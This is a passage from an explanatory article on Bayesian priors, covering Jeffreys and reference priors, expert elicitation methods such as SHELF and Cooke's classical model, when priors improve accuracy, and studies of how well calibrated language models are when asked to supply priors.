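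*Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) calls the theorem a fundamental justification of the Bayesian approach, because learning from exchangeable data is equivalent to assigning a prior. The theorem is the most useful of these arguments for a working statistician, since it explains what a prior on a parameter means. But it assumes a person already has coherent probabilities for every sequence, and it doesn't require that person to learn from the data. A doctor who is certain that θ is 0.5 has exchangeable beliefs, and no number of successes will change them.

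The sequence must also be endless. If two cards, one red and one black, are drawn without replacement, both orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But the second card never matches the first, and no distribution over θ can produce that.

Exchangeability can also be the wrong judgement. If the twelve patients come from four clinics that differ, their order carries information. The doctor might still treat patients as exchangeable within a clinic, and the clinics as exchangeable with one another. The result is a hierarchical model, in which each clinic has its own θ and these values come from a common distribution. Sosa and colleagues use exchangeability to justify such models. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) states that the theorem leaves the choice of μ open.

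### Flat on which scale?

Bayes and Laplace would have chosen a uniform prior, reasoning that someone who knows nothing has no reason to favour one value of θ over another. But that person also knows nothing about the odds of success, θ/(1 − θ), and a prior that is uniform on θ is not uniform on the odds.

A uniform prior on θ isn't flat on the odds. It gives a probability of 0.167 to odds between 1 and 2, 0.083 to odds between 2 and 3, and only 0.009 to odds between 9 and 10. It isn't flat on the logarithm of the odds either, where its density peaks at even odds. A prior that is flat on the log-odds is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) in θ, so it rises without limit near 0 and 1. This prior, Beta(0, 0), is "improper" because the area under its curve is infinite. After nine successes and three failures it still gives a proper posterior, Beta(9, 3), but if all twelve patients had done better,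 the posterior would have been improper too.

Jeffreys looked for a rule that would give equivalent priors on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data tend to distinguish a value of the parameter from its neighbours. For one patient, let x be 1 if the patient does better and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the likelihood is

x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

and its slope with respect to θ is

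x/θ − (1 − x)/(1 − θ) = (x − θ)/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since x has a variance of θ(1 − θ), the information is

I(θ) = θ(1 − θ)/[θ(1 − θ)]² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information from n patients is n times that from one patient. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information, and therefore to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½). This is the Beta(½, ½) distribution.

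Because of the square root, two statisticians who apply Jeffreys's rule on different scales get the same posterior. If φ is another scale, such as the log-odds, the information about φ is I(θ) multiplied by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is √I(θ) multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, which is how a probability density changes when one moves from θ to φ. The Jeffreys prior is flat when the scale is the angle whose sine is √θ. On that scale the data distinguish neighbouring values equally well everywhere.

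For nine successes in twelve trials, the choice between these priors makes only a small difference. The last row of the table adds a prior that weakly favours values near 0.5.

| Prior | Worth in patients | Posterior | Posterior mean | Probability that θ is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log-odds, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.750 | 0.033 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | Beta(9.5, 3.5) | 0.731 | 0.039 |
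| Flat on θ, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | Beta(10, 4) | 0.714 | 0.046 |
| Leaning towards 0.5, Beta(2, 2) | 4 | Beta(11, 5) | 0.688 | 0.059 |

### Other rules for choosing a prior

Jeffreys's rule works less well with several parameters. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, it gives an interval for the mean that is slightly narrower than Student's t interval, as though one more patient had taken part. Jeffreys preferred to treat the mean and the variance separately here.

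José-Miguel Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979 to deal with such problems. A reference prior is the one that the data are expected to change most, in the limit of a very large sample, so that the prior contributes as little as possible. With a single well-behaved parameter, it is the same as the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, the statistician ranks them by interest, and for the mean of normal data the result is Student's interval. A drawback is that the prior can depend on which quantity is of interest. A statistician interested in the mean and one interested in the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation may start from different priors for the same unknowns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prior describes a person's beliefs.

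Edwin Jaynes, a physicist, suggested starting from whatever one knows. His maximum-entropy rule chooses, among all the distributions that fit this knowledge, the one with the highest value of −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose θ can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and earlier treatments of this kind suggest an average of 0.6. The rule gives the three values probabilities of 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554. If one knew nothing about the average, each would get 1/3. The method is attractive when the possibilities form a natural list. With a continuous θ, the answer depends on the scale on which one treats a flat distribution as the most spread out, which is the same problem that flat priors have.

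A weakly informative prior excludes absurd values but otherwise has little influence on the result. The Beta(2, 2) prior in the table is an example, with 95% of its probability between 0.09 and 0.91.

Gelman gives a good reason to use a prior with at least some information in a 2012 article in *Epidemiology*. A sociologist had found that 56% of the children of the most attractive parents in a survey were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two-sided p-value was about 0.2. With a flat prior on the difference, this gives a 90% probability that attractive parents really have more daughters. Gelman would not bet at those odds, because known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, change it by less than half a percentage point. A prior centred on zero that takes this into account reduces the probability to about 60%.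 The seemingly cautious flat prior leads to an overconfident conclusion because it treats enormous effects as entirely plausible.

### Subjective and objective Bayesians

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published opposing papers by James Berger and Michael Goldstein on whether to use default priors. Berger argued for objective Bayesian analysis, which uses them. Few projects have time to elicit beliefs carefully, and a model with dozens of parameters needs more judgements than any expert can sensibly make. Scientists and regulators also often want an analysis that doesn't depend on who carried it out. Default priors such as reference priors provide one, and statisticians have studied how they behave in repeated use. Berger was much more critical of people who casually choose a vague-looking prior, since it may have a large effect that they never notice.

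Goldstein replied, in effect, that a probability has to represent some person's belief. If a default prior gives a 95% probability that the new treatment is better, but neither the doctor nor anyone else believes the prior, it is unclear what the 95% means or why anyone should act on it. He argued that subjective analysis is the only feasible approach to many large practical problems, such as forecasting with a complicated computer model of a physical system. In such forecasting, data are sparse and most of the available information is expert knowledge of how far to trust the model. When specifying a full prior is too demanding, he would elicit only means, variances and correlations, and update those.

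Goldstein has the stronger position on what the probabilities mean. The coherence arguments, whatever their merits, concern a person's beliefs, and they don't support a prior that changes with the parameter of interest. But Berger's case doesn't really depend on those arguments. For example, the Jeffreys interval is worth reporting for its coverage, which is a classical reason. A default prior is best seen as a convention that has worked well. It suits a question with plenty of data and little agreed background knowledge, but it would be a poor choice for the sex-ratio study.

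### The prior as a testable assumption

Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013) that the prior is part of the model, like the likelihood, rather than a belief or a neutral starting point. Because the model is known to be false in some respects, they say a statistician should fit it, simulate data from the fitted model, check whether the real data look different, and change whatever has failed. They compare this to testing a scientific theory by its consequences, and they think it describes good Bayesian practice better than the usual account, in which probability simply shifts towards the true hypothesis.

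The four clinics illustrate such a check. Suppose that all three patients did better at three of the clinics and none did at the fourth. If every patient has the same θ, all 220 arrangements of nine successes are equally probable. Only four of them have this pattern, so its probability is 4/220, or 1.8%, whatever the prior for θ. A statistician who saw the pattern should consider giving each clinic its own θ, but if the prior had left that model out, applying Bayes' theorem alone would never lead to it.

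Strict Bayesians object that choosing a prior by checking several against the data abandons coherence. A comment under *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* quotes the statistician Stephen Walker, who holds that a prior chosen this way cannot represent genuine prior beliefs, so the posterior is meaningless. Gelman and Shalizi would agree that such a prior doesn't represent beliefs but deny that this matters, since they never treated the prior as a belief. A more practical danger is that someone who revises a model after seeing the data can keep revising it until they like the answer. This is one reason drug regulators want the prior fixed in advance.

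A prior can be tested more thoroughly when more parameters share it. The twelve patients give evidence about only one θ, so they can show that a prior was wildly wrong but not whether its shape was right. Nine successes in twelve rule out neither the sceptic's Beta(10, 10) nor the optimist's Beta(15, 5). With a hundred similar treatments, each with its own θ, the spread of results would show fairly directly what the prior should have been.

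## How is an expert's judgement turned into a prior?

Often there is no large set of similar treatments to learn from, and the people who treat the disease have most of the knowledge about θ. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning their knowledge into a probability distribution. Polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries, is so rare in children that MYPAN, a trial of two drugs for it, was planned for only 40 patients. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion* describes how fifteen specialists from the EU and Turkey met before the trial and agreed that the most likely remission rates within six months were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate mofetil. The statisticians planned to update this prior with the results from the 40 patients.

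### Experts, question and evidence

Somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. In MYPAN, an expert was a consultant in a relevant branch of children's medicine who had treated at least one case every two years on average, according to *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*. Requiring experience of the disease is sensible, but Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations correlate with good judgement about uncertain facts. They recommend a varied group. With fewer than five people, one outlier can skew the average, and beyond twelve, an extra person adds very little.

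Experts may also want a particular answer. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) elicited priors from three specialists for a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. All three had been involved in developing or studying the test, and two had helped to write the trial's grant application. There may be few other people who know enough about a new test, but readers of the prior should at least be told about the experts' involvement.

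The experts then need a question about something observable in principle, because nobody can observe θ itself. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, recommend asking for quantities that experts might meet in their own work, so the facilitator (the person who runs the session) could ask how many of 1,000 similar patients would do better on the new treatment. The group should be large, because an expert asked about only the next twelve patients has to allow for chance as well as for uncertainty about θ. If a statistician mistook all the spread in the expert's answer for uncertainty about θ, a prior that should have the weight of 16 patients would get the weight of about 6.

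A prior for two related quantities needs more care. A doctor who learned that cyclophosphamide worked better than expected would probably raise the estimate for the other drug too, and separate distributions for the two remission rates would omit this connection. The MYPAN experts instead gave opinions on the remission rate with cyclophosphamide and on how the two drugs compare, two quantities that are easier to treat as independent.

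Before anyone gives a number, the experts should review the evidence together. People judge an event more probable if they can easily recall examples of it, a bias called availability, so doctors may give too much weight to their own recent patients. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends a dossier of all the relevant evidence, which the experts read and add to beforehand and keep in front of them throughout. The MYPAN organisers presented adult trials and case reports but held back the results of one recent trial of the same two drugs in a related disease. They combined those results with the experts' opinions afterwards, so holding them back avoided counting the same data twice.

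Experts also need training, because few of them normally think in medians and quartiles. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed instructions to a panel that never met. The answers showed that the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

### From quartiles to a beta distribution

An expert who is asked for a best estimate and then a 95% interval is likely to be overconfident and give an interval that is too narrow. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. Scientists make the same mistake about their own measurements. In a 1986 analysis by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, reproduced in slides published by the National Academies, the reported intervals for a physical constant missed today's best value for more than two decades.

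One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes first. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on training courses how probable it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. Another cause is that people don't distinguish between high probabilities. When O'Hagan asked people for a taxi journey time they were 95% sure, or "almost sure", not to exceed, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes with either wording.

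In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, the expert therefore gives the numbers in a different order. The expert starts with a lower and an upper limit, outside which the true value would be very surprising. This makes the expert think about extremes before settling on an estimate, and the two limits pull the estimate in opposite directions. The expert then gives the median, which θ is equally likely to be above or below, and finally the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The expert never has to judge a probability as small as 5%.

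Suppose an expert does this before the twelve patients are treated, and gives limits of 0.3 and 0.8, a median of 0.55 and quartiles of 0.47 and 0.63. The facilitator can check the answers with bets like Ramsey's. The expert should find a prize for θ being between 0.47 and 0.63 exactly as attractive as the same prize for θ being outside that range. If the expert prefers one, the quartiles need to change.

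A statistician then looks for a beta distribution that matches the expert's median and quartiles. Beta(9, 7.5) has a median of 0.547 and quartiles of 0.463 and 0.629, all within 0.01 of the expert's. Its effective sample size is 16.5 patients. Beta(9.7, 8) fits even better and has an effective sample size of nearly 18, but no expert's opinion is precise enough to justify choosing one over the other. If the expert had given quartiles of 0.46 and 0.64, the best fit would have been equivalent to about 14 patients, and with 0.48 and 0.62 it would have been equivalent to about 23. The weight of an elicited prior therefore depends heavily on differences that the expert can barely distinguish.

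The facilitator then tells the expert what the curve implies. Under Beta(9, 7.5), there is a 35% chance that θ is below 0.5, a 5% chance that it is above 0.74, and a 3% chance that it lies outside the limits the expert gave. There is also about a one in five chance that nine or more of the next twelve patients would do better. If any of this seems wrong to the expert, they should revise the quartiles, and the fitting starts again.

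Once nine of the twelve have done better, the posterior is Beta(18, 10.5). Its mean is 18/28.5, or 0.632, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.45 to 0.80. The probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.075, compared with 0.046 under the uniform prior and 0.141 under the sceptical one.

Some facilitators instead divide the scale into about ten bins and have the expert distribute counters among them. Experts find this easy, but they tend to spread the counters too evenly. O'Hagan asked one group for the probability that China would win fewer than 60 medals at the next Summer Olympics, and the average answer was 0.077. Another group gave separate probabilities for "50 to 59" and "less than 50", and these added up to 0.104. The experiment was small, but the difference was in the expected direction.

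The facilitator should write down the question, the evidence, each answer and the reasons for it, so that readers can check whether the prior has any basis. In *Distribird*, Süli, Eigner and Hollós (2026) asked language models for priors on parameters that were made up or that nobody could measure. In 11 of 30 cases, the models gave a confident distribution with no evidence to support it.

### Averaging experts who disagree

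With several experts, a statistician can combine their distributions by formula. If expert i has the prior fᵢ(θ) and the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the linear pool is the weighted average

f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + …

and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean

f(θ) = k × f₁(θ)^w₁ × f₂(θ)^w₂ × …

where k makes the area under the curve equal to 1.

Suppose one expert has a Beta(8, 12) prior, with mean 0.4, and another has a Beta(16, 4) prior, with mean 0.8, and the two are weighted equally. The linear pool has two humps, one for each expert. The logarithmic pool of two beta distributions is another beta distribution with averaged parameters. Here it is Beta(12, 8), which has a single hump near 0.6.

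| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Prior standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Prior probability that θ is between 0.5 and 0.7 | 15% | 64% |
| Posterior mean after 9 successes in 12 | 0.747 | 0.656 |

The experts gave probabilities of 18% and 13% to the range from 0.5 to 0.7, so the logarithmic pool gives the most probability to values that neither of them thought likely. It also lets any expert veto a value by giving it zero probability, because the pooled probability is then zero too. The linear pool keeps the disagreement visible. It is a mixture of the experts' priors, so the data shift its weights towards the expert who predicted better, from 50% each to 14% and 86% after nine successes. An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that pooling the priors and then updating gives the same answer as updating each prior and then pooling. This is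 true of the linear pool only if the weights are updated too.

Some analysts give every expert a weight of 1 in the logarithmic pool, which treats each opinion as fresh evidence. Zou and Liu (2026) prove in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* that this is the right calculation if the experts' errors are independent, but that the pool concentrates around a wrong value if they share a bias. Suppose ten experts each give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.12, and all have read the same misleading report, which makes their estimates 0.1 too high. The pooled standard deviation is 0.12/√10, or 0.038, so the truth is 2.6 standard deviations from the pooled mean. Independent errors seem to be rare. Williams and colleagues cite a review that found correlations of at least 0.67 between experts in 93% of the elicitation studies it tested.

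### Weighting experts by test questions

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which borrows a p-value from classical hypothesis testing, weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain the true answer with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is the share of the N true answers that fell in each range, then, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out, the test statistic is

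T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the p-value, the probability of a T at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. The method multiplies it by an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The information score is the average over questions of Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to each range and r is the share of the whole scale that the range takes up.

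For example, two experts might each answer ten seed questions. On every question, the cautious expert's 5%–95% quantile range covers the middle 60% of the scale, and the bold expert's covers the middle 20%.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

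The bold expert is five times as informative but missed six answers out of ten, which lowers the p-value about 300-fold. Cooke's method also drops experts who score below a cut-off, chosen to give the pooled distribution the best possible score. In 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed, three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and the final weight typically went to one or two people.

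An expert's weight can therefore depend heavily on a few seed questions. In the motor neurone study, Cooke's method gave the three experts weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Four of the ten seed questions asked for cases per 100,000 people rather than percentages, and the first expert's answers to these were far from the others'. Without those four questions, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the first expert, who may only have misunderstood the unit, would have had the most influence instead of none.

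The p-value also assumes the seed questions are independent. If they all concern the same unusual year, a well-calibrated expert may miss many of them. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 because of such dependence. Correcting for it made the scores more accurate but didn't improve the pooled forecasts. In these simulations, weighting by performance without a cut-off beat equal weights by 13% to 19%, while weighting with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing.

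The early evidence for Cooke's method was partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague compared weighting schemes using the method's own scoring formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. Later analyses used some seed questions to set the weights and others to test them, and the method still did better than equal weighting. This test is fairer, but doing well on seed questions isn't quite the same as doing well on the question of interest, whose answer nobody knows yet.

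### Discussion instead of a formula

Combining experts' judgements with a formula does not reveal whether one expert disagrees because they misread a unit or because they know of an important study that the others missed. Talking it through can reveal the reason, but a senior or forceful person may dominate the discussion, and a group seeking agreement can become overconfident.

The Delphi method lets experts exchange a little information while keeping them apart. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for probability distributions in which the process stops after a fixed number of rounds and the analyst averages the final answers. The IDEA protocol has two rounds, with a discussion among the experts between them, and then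 pools the final answers.

In SHELF, the experts write down their judgements privately, then see them all and discuss the differences. They will rarely end up believing the same thing, so they try to agree on what a rational impartial observer, who had seen their judgements and listened to the discussion, might reasonably believe. O'Hagan reports that experts have never failed to agree on this. A weighted average of three doctors' opinions need not be anyone's opinion, whereas the distribution agreed in SHELF is meant to represent the observer's. The observer is fictional, but people can at least ask whether a given distribution would be reasonable for such a person to hold.

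The facilitator has to watch for a group distribution narrower than the experts' initial disagreement when no new argument justifies it. O'Hagan gives an example from a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85 in Britain. The five experts settled on a probability of 0.2 that the rate would rise by more than 4% by 2035, although only one of them had privately given a probability below 0.25. They had reasons, but the record did not include them, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader would rightly doubt the figure.

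Williams and colleagues tried three of these methods on the same three experts and ten seed questions. SHELF scored best on two measures of accuracy and Cooke's method on the third, and every combined distribution beat the best individual expert on at least two of the three. But ten questions are very few, and the experts had already considered them once before giving their SHELF answers. Hanea and colleagues know of no comparison large enough to settle which protocol is best. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found little evidence for most of the choices the guidelines recommend.

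### Does opinion belong in a scientific analysis?

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan acknowledge in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* (2005) that sceptics think elicitation cannot, or perhaps should not, be done. O'Hagan responds that every stage of science requires judgement, including the choice of what to measure and which model to fit. He accepts that judgement is subjective, but considers elicitation scientific when people base it on evidence, guard against known biases and document their reasoning so that others can criticise it.

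The usual objection to elicitation is that an expert's opinion is no substitute for data, and Hanea and colleagues, who favour elicitation, agree. They would use it only when other evidence is insufficient and there is little chance of getting more. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* likewise describes it as an addition to other evidence. Most of the FDA's examples of informative priors use data from earlier trials or other groups of patients.

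The objection is strongest against the idea that a prior "worth 16 patients" is as good as data from 16 patients. O'Hagan argues that collecting data with as much information as an elicited distribution would nearly always cost much more than the elicitation. But the 16 measures the expert's confidence, not the expert's knowledge. If the expert is overconfident and the standard deviation should be one and a half times as large, the prior should count for only about 7 patients. Data from 16 real patients don't have this problem, provided the patients resemble those in the trial.

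*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* draws on work in decision theory to raise a different objection, that what experts know may not take the form of probabilities at all. The beliefs of people who make Ellsberg's choices with the urn are an example. An expert who can't honestly choose between two sets of quartiles could give both, and the statistician could report the posterior under each.

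Refusing to elicit a prior doesn't keep opinion out of the analysis, though. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. Experts' opinions had supplied figures in 23 of them, and only four gave details of how the company had obtained those opinions. A documented prior is a clear improvement on that. O'Hagan's argument is stronger where decisions can't wait and data will always be scarce, as in MYPAN. Even then, the analysis should also show the result under a default prior. For the twelve patients, the probability that the new treatment is better is 92.5% with the expert's prior and 95.4% with the uniform one, so a reader can see that the expert's prior made the conclusion slightly more cautious.

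## When does a prior make an estimate more accurate?

Whether the expert's Beta(9, 7.5) prior brought the estimate of θ closer to the truth is a separate question, and classical tools are good for answering it. The usual measure is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples.

Suppose a prior has mean u and an effective sample size of m, and the study has n patients. The posterior mean gives the prior mean a weight of w = m/(m + n) and the sample proportion the rest. The sample proportion is right on average and has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. The posterior mean is wrong by w(u − θ) on average, but its variance is smaller by a factor of (1 − w)². Mean squared error is the squared average error plus the variance, so the posterior mean is more accurate if

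w²(θ − u)² + (1 − w)² × θ(1 − θ)/n < θ(1 − θ)/n

Subtracting the second term from both sides leaves w(2 − w) × θ(1 − θ)/n on the right. Dividing by w², and using the fact that (2 − w)/w equals (m + 2n)/m, gives

(θ − u)² < θ(1 − θ) × (2/m + 1/n)

With the expert's m of 16.5, twelve patients and a true θ of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.049. The prior therefore helps if its mean is within 0.22 of the truth. The expert's mean was 0.545, so the prior would help a lot. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, for this prior and three earlier ones.

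| Estimate from 12 patients | More accurate than the sample proportion if θ is between | Typical error if θ = 0.6 | Typical error if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample proportion | | 0.141 | 0.087 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Expert's prior, Beta(9, 7.5) | 0.33 and 0.74 | 0.067 | 0.208 |
| Sceptical prior, Beta(10, 10) | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.252 |
| Optimistic prior, Beta(15, 5) | 0.54 and 0.89 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

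If θ is 0.6, the sample proportion would need about 53 patients to be as accurate as an estimate that combines the expert's prior with data from twelve. If θ is 0.9, using the expert's prior more than doubles the error.

The doctor doesn't know θ, so the condition can't show whether a particular prior is helping, but it does show which priors are dangerous. A prior mean within one standard error of the truth, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), improves the estimate however much weight it gets. A prior mean farther away than that still improves the estimate if m is small enough, but makes it worse if m is too large. The statisticians Samaniego and Reneau published a slightly different form of the condition in 1994, which *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches* (Neath and Langenfeld, 2012) reviews.

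But a bad guess with a small weight helps very little. The best weight, m, is θ(1 − θ)/(θ − u)², whatever the sample size. If the prior mean is three standard errors from the truth, even this weight reduces the mean squared error by only 10%.

Some priors help however much data there is, because the 2/m in the condition remains as n grows and the 1/n shrinks towards zero. For measurements with a normal prior, Zou and Liu give the matching result that the prior helps at every sample size if its mean is within √2, or 1.41, prior standard deviations of the truth. In the blood-pressure example, the prior was centred on a fall of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, so it always helps if the true fall is between 1.2 and 6.8 points. If the true fall is 10 points, the prior helps only in a trial of three patients or fewer, and in a trial of 100 it doubles the mean squared error.

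### The first words of a novel

Samaniego tested this on 99 of his students, in an experiment that Neath and Langenfeld describe. The parameter was the share of pages that begin with a word of six or more letters in an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage*. Each student guessed the share and chose how to weight the guess against a random sample of 10 pages. The true share was 228 of 758 pages, or 0.301. Once the true share is known, the condition determines which students' estimates would be more accurate on average than the sample proportion, so nobody needs to draw any samples.

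Of the 99 students, 88 did better than the sample proportion. For 66 of them, the guess was within one standard error (0.145) of the truth, so the guess alone would have done better than the sample proportion.

This is good evidence that people with ordinary knowledge and no special training can supply a useful prior, though it is weaker than 88 wins out of 99 suggests, because a win can be tiny. One student guessed 0.73, which was far too high, but gave the data a weight of 0.8 and so still won, with a mean squared error only 1% lower than the sample proportion's. The sample was also very small. With 100 pages instead of 10, a guess would have to be within 0.046 of the truth to do better than the data alone. The students also had no reason to want a high or low answer, unlike specialists estimating the benefit of a test they helped develop.

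Neath and Langenfeld repeated the comparison for 95% intervals, with a penalty for an interval's length and for the distance by which it missed the truth. Of the 99 students, 90 did better than the classical interval, but 14 of those 90 had intervals with less than 95% coverage, including one with 69%. The result depends on the penalty for near misses being small. Most of the classical interval's penalty came from its length (0.098, compared with 0.018 for misses), so a student could gain by shortening the interval and missing more often, which someone who had promised 95% coverage would not consider an improvement.

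### How overconfident can an expert be?

The same algebra shows how overconfident experts can be before their priors stop making estimates more accurate. Suppose many experts each give a normal prior for a different drug's effect, and their prior means are typically wrong by c times the standard deviation they stated. If c² is at most 2, their priors make the estimates more accurate on average at every sample size. If c² is larger, the priors do so only in trials with fewer than m/(c² − 2) patients.

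We can estimate c from calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, c can be calculated from the share of 95% intervals that contain the truth. The table does this for priors stated to be worth 100 patients.

| Share of 95% intervals that contain the truth | Stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of | What the prior is really worth | Prior helps on average in trials of |
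|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 100 patients | any size |
| 83% | 1.4 | 50 patients | any size |
| 65% | 2.1 | 23 patients | up to 41 patients |
| 44% | 3.4 | 9 patients | up to 10 patients |
| 9% | 17 | a third of a patient | no size |

Mild overconfidence therefore does little harm. But in some of the studies of human judgement mentioned earlier, people's 95% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time, and priors from people that overconfident would make the estimates in most trials less accurate.

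The largest body of evidence on real experts comes from Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 17 years of the method's use, and *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. Calleo's reanalysis showed that individual experts generally do badly on the seed questions, though dependence between the questions accounts for some of their low scores.

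Combining the experts' estimates with Cooke's performance weights seems to help. These weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test them. In a fairer test, on seed questions that had not been used to set the weights, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins would be 0.001.

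That is fairly strong evidence for weighting experts by performance, but it doesn't show that their priors are worth using, because neither side of the comparison is an analysis that leaves out expert opinion. Counting wins also doesn't measure their size. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge that validation is difficult because people turn to experts when other data do not exist. Cooke devised the method and wrote or co-wrote much of the work that supports it, although Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that other researchers have used the database for cross-validation since its publication in 2008.

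### Asking a language model

Interviewing experts takes weeks, and a large language model can suggest a prior in minutes. Several papers in 2025 were encouraging. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for priors on the risk factors for heart disease and on the ingredients that affect the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every effect right. The size of the effects was harder. Each model supplied a narrower and a wider set of priors, and for heart disease each put 60% or 65% confidence in the narrower set. For Claude and Gemini, the wider set agreed better with the data. (The standard here was an estimate from the same data, which could itself be wrong.)

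*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) used Gemini to turn verbal descriptions into priors for a coin's chance of heads. "No information" became the uniform distribution, as it should. "Quite confident" that the coin was fair became Beta(5, 5), which carries only as much weight as ten tosses and puts 5% of its probability outside the range from 0.21 to 0.79. This tests whether a model can translate words into a distribution, not whether it has any information about the quantity.

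*Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most enthusiastic verdict on priors supplied by chatbots, but its informative priors seem never to have entered the calculation. The paper compared two schedules of radiotherapy in 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Three chatbots supplied priors for the hazard ratio, the death rate on one schedule divided by the rate on the other. All the priors led to nearly the same posterior, which the paper presents as reassuring, but the posteriors should have differed. The chatbot Grok's informative prior had a median of 1.07 and 95% of its probability between 0.89 and 1.28. With an almost flat prior, the data gave a median of 2.76 and a 95% interval from 0.99 to 10.4. Grok's prior is about 40 times as precise as the data, so the posterior median should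 have been about 1.1, but the paper reports 2.71. With that prior, the probability that the newer schedule is worse would have been roughly 84%, not the reported 97.5%.

Evans and colleagues also cite a finding by Arai and colleagues that priors from language models could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. This helps only if the priors are accurate and not overconfident.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models, all since superseded, 400 questions about personality, health, salaries and jobs. The answers could be calculated from large data sets but did not appear in published sources. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the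 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Making the models reason for longer widened their intervals but did not reliably make them contain the true value more often.

The wording of the question may explain part of this shortfall. One of the prompts asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". A survey of many thousands of people has a very narrow confidence interval, so a model could reasonably give a narrow interval even if its estimate of the percentage was uncertain. This probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because the estimates themselves were often far off. On one set of American health questions, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

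Hobor and colleagues largely repaired the intervals by using 30% of the questions to work out how much to widen them. This brought coverage on the other questions close to 95% in most cases. Like Cooke's method, it requires questions with known answers that resemble the question of interest.

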